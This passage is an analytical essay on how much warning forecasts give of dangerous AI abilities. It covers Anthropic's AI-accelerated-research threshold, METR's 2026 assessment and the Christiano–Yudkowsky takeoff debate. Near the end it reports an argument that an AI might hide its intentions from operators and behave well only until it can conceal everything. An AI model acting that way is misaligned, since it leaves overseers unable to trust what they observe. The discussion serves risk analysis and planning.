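A 20-step task shows how this happens. If the model must get every step right and has the same independent chance p of success on each, its chance of completing the task is p^20. Suppose p rises by five percentage points a year.

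| Year | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 85% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 90% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 36% |

In year 0, testers who tried the whole task 100 times would probably see no successes, and two years later they would see only about four. Over the next two years the success rate rises ninefold to 36%, and at 99% per step it would be 82%. Someone who measured individual steps from the beginning would have seen the per-step success rate rise in a straight line and could have predicted the 36% four years ahead.

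This makes the ability easier to forecast, but its effects are just as sudden. A terrorist who gets 17 of 20 steps right has no weapon, so the all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised tracks the harm more closely. The calculation also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If a new technique lets a model find and repair half its mistakes, a success rate of 90% per step becomes 95%, and success on the whole task triples from 12% to 36% at once. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted that jump, but someone who knew about the technique might have.

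Later research suggests that the marking explains only part of the suddenness. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a particular level, even when the researchers used a smooth measure of performance. Loss usually falls predictably as developers use more computation, so forecasters who know the critical level for a task can estimate how much computation a model will need to reach it. But they can learn that level only after some model has passed it, which is too late for the first warning of a dangerous ability.

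*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several attempts to get round this. In one, researchers gave small models extra training on a task, which moved the point at which the ability appeared, and fitted a curve to the shift. Another group compared 31 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of about −0.95 between how badly a model predicted text and how well it scored, which accounts for about 90% of the variation in their scores. This is good evidence that general ability rises smoothly, but it doesn't show when a model will first complete a particular dangerous task.

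The laboratory trial suggests how finer measurements might help with real dangers. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps in the work, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step, even though the AI group was no more likely to finish all three core tasks. Had the researchers counted only completed viruses, they would have seen nine successes among 153 people and no sign that AI was helping. If better models raise the success rate at each step, the number of novices who finish could climb steeply after years of changing little, and the results for individual steps would show the improvement first. To collect those results, the researchers had to know beforehand how someone would make a virus.

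## A threshold for AI-accelerated research, met in 2026

AI companies can test whether AI speeds up AI research, a potentially dangerous ability, in their own offices, without recruiting novices for a laboratory trial. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought somebody would probably build the first such machine before 2000. That did not happen, but in October 2024 Anthropic turned a version of his argument into a capability threshold. The company worried that AI able to advance AI development could bring new dangers faster than anyone could test for them.

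Faster research also shortens the warning time for every other dangerous ability. Suppose an ability is 36 months away at the old pace and its safeguard takes 20 months to build, so the safeguard will be ready 16 months early. If progress doubles in speed but the safeguard still takes 20 months, the ability arrives in 18 months and the safeguard is two months late.

### What counts as crossing it

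Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before.
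- The baseline is the rate it would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computation.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

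Anthropic found this threshold hard to define. In March 2025 it had separate thresholds for AI that could do an entry-level researcher's job and AI that dramatically accelerated progress. It changed the definition in April 2026 and again in July, after staff raised a difficult case. In that case, researchers are running out of easy ideas, which would halve the pace of progress, but AI tools double it again, so the overall pace doesn't change. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue as before. The threshold is meant to capture the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which helps even more with the next model.

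The decision makes sense for that purpose, but it gives up some warning. AI could already be doing a large part of the work while other obstacles hold back progress. If those obstacles eased, progress could speed up suddenly, and someone watching only the overall pace would have seen nothing unusual beforehand.

The word "expect", by contrast, lets Anthropic act on a forecast of a doubling. A new model's test scores reflect research that has already happened, so a company that waits to observe the doubling will find out late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

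### A year of signals

The first public warning in this sequence came about a year before the threshold was met. *wunan's shortform* reproduces a November 2025 comment by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk on one of Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents the company publishes with new models. Anthropic's tests of research ability were nearly saturated, and the typical heavy user on its staff reported working twice as fast with AI. Wijk thought the company had given very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. He also suspected that the staff's reports were inflated, so he was warning about missing evidence more than predicting an acceleration.

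In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion but not with the support for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, meaning measurements that change before the results show up in finished models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

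Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up progress considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but it still found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Over a year, that is about eleven days' less progress than a doubling would bring, which is too small a difference to measure.

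METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although the catastrophic risk from its models was then low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it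 had observed from current models.

A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

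### What METR could measure

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on whether progress had doubled. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use, and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

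The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made other reasonable analytic choices, such as a different assumption about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

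When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The measured acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. An index that rises 20 points a year is rising twice as fast as a baseline of 10 points, but only 1.4 times as fast as a baseline of 14. METR's comparison period included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Under Anthropic's policy, the comparison is with its *fastest* sustained progress, so METR's figure of 1.9 would not show whether the threshold was met even if it were exact.

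Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. But the scores for newer models that Anthropic had used only internally make that explanation hard to defend and a lasting acceleration more plausible. Outsiders who extrapolated from public releases therefore had a shorter and more misleading series of scores than Anthropic did.

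Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning and have to take its word for much of the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out another limit, that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on those tasks may be weak evidence of the ability to choose a good research direction.

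METR was least certain about what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

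The first step separates better algorithms from more computation. In Anthropic's illustrative baseline, computation and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for combined growth of 9×. Doubling the pace raises that to 81×. If computation still grows threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, an improvement that would take three years at the baseline pace. Cotra thinks algorithmic progress would need to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

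Next, researchers need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and computation equal importance,

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computation for experiments)

where each quantity is measured relative to what it would have been on the old trend. If computation for experiments stays on that trend, making algorithmic progress twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and making it three times as fast takes nine times as much.

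The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to keep adding more labour to maintain the new pace. Because the faster progress had already lasted several months, Cotra raises her estimate to around ten times. That is equivalent to each researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times faster, which would help more than giving each of them nine colleagues.

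Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra says that substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible.

The calculation also assumes that computation for experiments stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably didn't. Researchers who can write experiments faster need more computation to run them, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to provide it. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out.

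Tadepalli uses a formula from ryan_greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than computation (exponents of 0.55 and 0.45). Under that formula, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if nothing else changes, or 4.2 times as much if computation for experiments is double its old trend.

Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. However, this understates AI's share if the extra computation became useful only because of AI.

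Each input limits how useful the other can be, so dividing the credit between them is partly a matter of convention. The division still matters for forecasting, because an acceleration that depends on extra computation will slow when the company can't buy more.

### How badly the forecasters missed

Less than three months before METR's assessment, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the timelines of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had become only slightly shorter. The project had also adopted a new forecasting method, because nobody knew which time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. The new method starts from how many times faster programmers work with AI and extrapolates the part of that number above 1. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they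 will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year.

After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz reports that ryan_greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, during the year.

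The size of the miss depends on which of the disputed figures is right. AI's own contribution is roughly

1 + AI's share × (overall speed-up − 1)

which gives the following results.

| Overall speed-up | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

In the bottom row, AI's contribution is about what ryan_greenblatt expected, so there is almost no forecasting error to explain. METR saw evidence that favours the top left figure, but most of it is redacted.

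Lifland and colleagues have looked for the causes of the miss in both their model's inputs and its structure. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading hypotheses concerns AI programming that is already close to the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Another clue is that in the typical model run that reaches a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, AI's *research taste*, its skill at judging which experiments are worth doing, already matched a median researcher's in September.

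They also found that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must recently have brought a larger gain in research speed than the point before. Someone could therefore have predicted the index perfectly and still missed the acceleration. The project's own record suggests the same mismatch between test scores and research speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July. Yet by November the research speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

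The new forecasts give much earlier dates. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the model runs that match METR's estimate have a median of February 2027. These dates depend heavily on METR's assessment, so they would be later if the acceleration turned out to be smaller or to have another cause.

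### How much warning there was

The length of the warning depends on when Anthropic actually crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that this had happened by 15 July. It may instead have happened by 29 October, when METR's access ended, which fits Cotra's view that the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic's statement implies that the decisive evidence was still to come.

The AI Futures Project's figures give a rough date for that third possibility. In one version of its forecast, it assumed that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November. The extra speed rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, AI alone would double the pace of progress around the start of January 2027. Two uncertain points are a poor basis for a trend, so this date only indicates the timescale.

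| Signal | Crossed by 15 July 2026 | Crossed by 29 October 2026 | Crossed around 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adopts a threshold, October 2024 | 21 months early | 24 months early | 26 months early |
| Wijk's comment, November 2025 | About 8 months early | About 11 months early | About 13 months early |
| Anthropic says it may be imminent, 2 November 2026 | Over 3 months late | 4 days late | 2 months early |
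| Anthropic says it has met the threshold, 10 November 2026 | Almost 4 months late | 12 days late | 7 weeks early |

Foresight gave by far the longest warning. Anthropic knew what to watch for about two years ahead, and Good had described the danger decades before that. But nobody in October 2024 could have known that the threshold would be met in about two years. The published extrapolations gave dates, but a planner who relied on those from August 2026 would have felt reassured when they should have been hurrying.

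The "expect" clause produced the only formal signal that may have come before the crossing. Seven weeks is enough time for some of what the policy requires. Anthropic must publish its next risk report within six months of the last one, by February 2027. Because it has met this threshold, it must also get an outside review if the public version leaves out important evidence, and it asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. Anthropic must separately analyse a dangerous internal model within 30 days, but only if the model is already in use, so a decision based on future models need not trigger this duty.

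The protective measures take longer. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It also plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or the models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The policy gives no deadline for this work. It recommends that the industry as a whole reach roughly RAND's security level 4, one step below the highest, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone.

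If these measures took 20 months, as the company's weapons safeguards did, work that began in October 2024 would have finished in June 2026, just before the earliest crossing date. Work that began at the time of Wijk's comment would finish in July 2027, too late for all three dates. A three-year security programme would finish too late even if it had started in October 2024.

Slowing development could make up the difference, but Anthropic commits to that in only two cases. It will delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has contained the risk and Anthropic has not. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

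## Which kind of predictability matters for the takeoff debate

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. An older dispute concerns how fast it would happen once AI begins to speed up its own development. The best-known participants are Paul Christiano, who has argued that AI will probably transform the world gradually, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden leap. Both think the outcome could be catastrophic.

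In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, so even in a "slow" takeoff the world economy would grow about six times as fast as usual. In a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3% to 3,000% without a period of about 30% growth in between. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely, though he has put the chance of a fast one at about 30%.

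Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued about the essay in writing. Yudkowsky expected economic growth of about 5% a year, never 3,000%, until a superintelligent AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought regulation would keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely speeds up its release when approval takes up the rest of the time.

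Some economists who expect far less dramatic change agree with him about output. Moll and Imas (2026) wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI's capabilities was already happening. They still considered growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and thought 4–5% a more reasonable guess. If they are right, output won't double in four years during that time, however capable AI becomes. A planner who waited for the 19% annual growth that such a doubling requires might therefore get no warning.

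### Whether slightly worse AI has slightly smaller effects

Christiano argues that change will be gradual because somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. He thinks the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one.

Yudkowsky accepted that the first step is often true in some sense but thought the second was invalid, because a design with 95% of the necessary technology may have less than 10% of the impact. AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. He also asked where to find the cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions.

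They also disagreed about what human evolution implies. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have built nothing like our technology. Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, so usefulness could leap while the traits it did select for changed gradually. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more evenly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the same counterargument. Yudkowsky answered that evolution still turned something like a chimpanzee into a human with fairly few new genes. He concluded that some small design changes must open up many new abilities at once, and that AI researchers could come across one. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be an example of such a change.

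Christiano found it hard to see why AIs working on their own would make almost no progress and then suddenly a great deal. Some observers now see the enormous investment in AI as evidence for his view, since it shows that people valued the weaker systems. People closer to Yudkowsky's view reply that they expected the sudden change only once AI could do AI research, so smooth progress before then proves little. I think that reply is fair, but it also means their view made few predictions that anyone could check before that point.

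### Three meanings of "continuous"

Many people in this debate call progress "continuous" or "discontinuous" instead of slow or fast. They have used "continuous" to mean three different things.

Some people call progress continuous if it never jumps well above its earlier trend. AI Impacts found that jumps worth more than about ten years of past progress are rare on measures people care about. It had verified around five when it wrote the page, before finishing the investigation. Grace later listed much larger jumps, but from hand-picked trends. AI Impacts' count excludes a technology's first step from zero, because the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters. This exclusion matters for dangerous abilities, which may also start from zero. But AI Impacts doubts that technologies often start high on any important measure, because some broader measure would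 usually have been rising already.

Others mean that progress is foreseeable. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, defined a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows what people would have expected from extrapolating past progress. A smooth curve may not meet this definition. For example, someone who has seen only the early part of an S-shaped curve can't tell where it will level off. Jumps can also be predictable. If a steadily rising number is rounded to the nearest whole number, the result changes only in jumps, but anyone who has seen a few can predict the next one.

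The word can also mean that change is slow enough for people to react, which is what a planner needs to know.

| "Continuous" means | How to check | How a planner could still be caught out |
|---|---|---|
| No jump above the earlier trend | Measure jumps in years of past progress | The trend itself speeds up |
| Foreseeable from the past | Compare earlier forecasts with results | The forecast is right but leaves too little time |
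| Slow enough to react | Compare warning time with response time | Nobody acts on the warning |

### Smooth progress that leaves no time

Yudkowsky's example of smooth progress without useful notice is the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942. The precursor that could almost sustain a reaction was the same pile of uranium and graphite about an hour earlier, so it gave little warning.

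Let k be the number of new fissions that each fission causes on average. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and

total fissions from each starting one = 1 / (1 − k)

so the total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Above 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. The builders raised k gradually by adding material, and k never jumped. But somebody who was watching for useful power would have seen almost nothing until the reaction could sustain itself.

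AI that improves AI could follow a similar path. AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that it could look much like one to the people living through it. (It wasn't convinced that this would happen, since feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's time horizon takes twelve months to double and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first two doublings take eighteen months, and the next eight take less than six months in total. Anyone who started work after the second doubling on a safeguard that takes six months to build would finish just after the tenth, even though progress had no sudden jumps. A forecaster who assumed a constant twelve-month doubling time would have expected the tenth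 doubling after ten years.

People can get less warning if they watch the wrong indicators. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) measures takeoff by how fast physical technology advances once AI can do all the intellectual work of science, counted in years of progress at the old human pace per calendar year. On the fast view, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while batteries, materials and spacecraft barely improve. Those technologies then make centuries of progress within months or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI also needs robots and factories to produce more computing equipment, so the process takes years and physical signs appear before AI has automated all scientific work. People watching factories would therefore get a warning only in the slow case, even if AI's test scores rose smoothly in both.

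### What people learn from weaker systems

Smooth progress still helps planners because weaker systems come first. Their failures are evidence of what can go wrong. Companies can practise on these systems, as Anthropic does when it repairs its weapons filters. An alarming incident also gives people a reason to spend money on safety, and one such incident was among the reasons for OpenAI's pause in August 2026.

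The Chicago pile also supports this argument. As it grew, Fermi's team counted neutrons and used the trend to estimate how much more material they would need. In the formula above, the total rises ever more steeply as k approaches 1, but 1 divided by the total falls in a straight line to zero. Because the physicists understood the reaction, they knew how to get a good forecast from a measurement that meant nothing to a bystander.

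Yudkowsky had an answer to this that applies to AI but not to uranium. An AI that can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it. It loses that reason once it is certain it can hide everything. Its ability to hide things may therefore improve smoothly while its harmful behaviour jumps from nothing to catastrophe. Meanwhile, operators who see a weaker AI avoiding things they dislike may simply be pleased with it. This objection is serious for an AI with goals of its own but has less force for misuse. A model that helps a customer with a cyberattack has no particular reason to hide that ability, so testers have a better chance of finding it early.

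He also doubted that people would respond well even to clear evidence. He wrote that during the Covid pandemic, governments let regulators work at a leisurely pace and didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested whether people take notice. According to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026), Christiano argued that the advances AI brought to mathematics in October surpassed those of the previous decade. He said many people found this "an extremely alarming warning shot", since machine-learning research is a lot like mathematics and might speed up in the same way. Machine-learning research is messier and more limited by computation, but companies are also putting far more effort into automating it. So a weaker system did give people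 a reason to act, but it did so late, when AI was probably already accelerating research at Anthropic.

### A jump that people prepared for

A sudden jump in progress can do no harm when people have seen it coming, as the Chicago pile shows. Fermi's team had rods of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, in place before the pile could sustain a reaction. They drew the last rod out in stages and pushed it back in when they had finished. They didn't need years of gradually stronger reactions to practise on, because they knew what would stop the reaction and could choose when to start it.

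Quantum code-breaking could turn out the same way. Going from factoring trivial numbers to breaking RSA would be an enormous jump on any chart of factoring records. But an agency that had already switched to secure new codes, early enough to protect its old secrets, would lose little. Its protection wouldn't depend on when the machine arrived or how far it exceeded the previous record.

Other foreseen jumps have been disastrous. Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb years in advance, but no defence could have protected a city from one in 1945. A careful team in Chicago could control its own reactor but couldn't have controlled one in another country. Foresight helps only if somebody knows of a safeguard that works, has time to build it and can get everyone who matters to use it.

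No safeguard yet exists for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. The hope is that AI will work out a solution during the takeoff. People can't install that solution in advance, however early the warning comes, but they can improve security and prepare to slow down, which would leave more time to look for one.

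### Christiano's forecasts in 2026

Christiano is a leading proponent of the view that AI progress will be gradual, but his recent statements show that this now gives him little reassurance. In his 9 September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought AI might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of that point, he wrote, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

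Two months later he gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He considered it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped the true risk was lower because governments might slow development down. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

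In the interview with Patel, published on 16 November, he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. His one-year estimate had thus risen from 4% to roughly 10% in ten weeks, though both figures are loose. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Because of that condition, the estimate can't be compared directly with September's 15%.

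Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's description is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016, which suggests that Christiano has not simply moved to Yudkowsky's side. But Christiano now sees "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. His forecast is also hard to reconcile with his old test. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled world output within a year, no four-year doubling could have come first, because output has not been growing at anything like 19% a year. But if Moll and Imas are right about the economy, the test might not be settled until long after the danger had arrived.

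Christiano also estimated the response time. He thought fixing the security of AI companies would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until security was fixed, because otherwise a thief could take the results and race ahead while the original developer slowed down for safety. This is meant to lengthen the warning time until it exceeds the response time. He acknowledged that few people share this view.

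### The dispute as a comparison of two times

In these terms, the two sides are closer than their forecasts suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20%. Both meant an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The table gives the chance that such an AI arrives before a measure is ready, if work on it began in late November 2026. The calculation uses exactly 50% for Kokotajlo and spreads each person's risk evenly over time.

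| Time the measure takes | Erdil | Kokotajlo | Christiano, if nobody slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 15% | 18% |
| 12 months | 10% | 28% | 33% |
| 20 months | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| 36 months | 27% | 63% | 70% |

The three were not forecasting exactly the same event, and an even spread is crude, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Still, although Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, on his figures a twelve-month measure has a one-in-ten chance of coming too late. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their difference was not huge and that the world needs a workable plan either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds that a plan is also bad if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027, with no fallback if they take longer.

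People who find smooth progress reassuring would have to name a measurement and show that it gives enough notice to put a particular safeguard in place. The strongest security needs about three years' notice. A record without large jumps isn't enough, because the slope of AI progress changed after 2024 and research sped up again in 2026, and each change brought the expected dates forward. They would also need to show that the people in charge would act when the measurement changed.

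Those who expect a leap still need to show that the time between the first recognisable sign, of any kind, and the danger itself is shorter than the response time. AlphaGo shows that a score can break its trend, but not how much notice someone who understood the method could have had. Yudkowsky's argument about concealment comes closest, because it gives a reason why a weaker AI might show no sign at all. Researchers can test part of it by checking whether models behave differently when they have reason to believe nobody is watching. Finding no difference would be weak evidence, though, if the models could tell they were being tested.

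Sceptics of a fast takeoff would have to show that something slows AI down after it has automated AI research. Tadepalli (2026) suggests in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that an AI that outdoes every human AI researcher might still need data from other fields to match the top experts there, and that collecting it could take a long time. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't studied it closely, and points out that METR's assessment of Anthropic contains no evidence either way. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project treat matching those experts as one more research milestone, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all intellectual work by the end of 2027. If AI instead took two years to get there after automating AI research, and work on safeguards began on the day of automation, a safeguard that takes twenty months to develop would be ready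 four months early and a three-year security programme would finish a year late.
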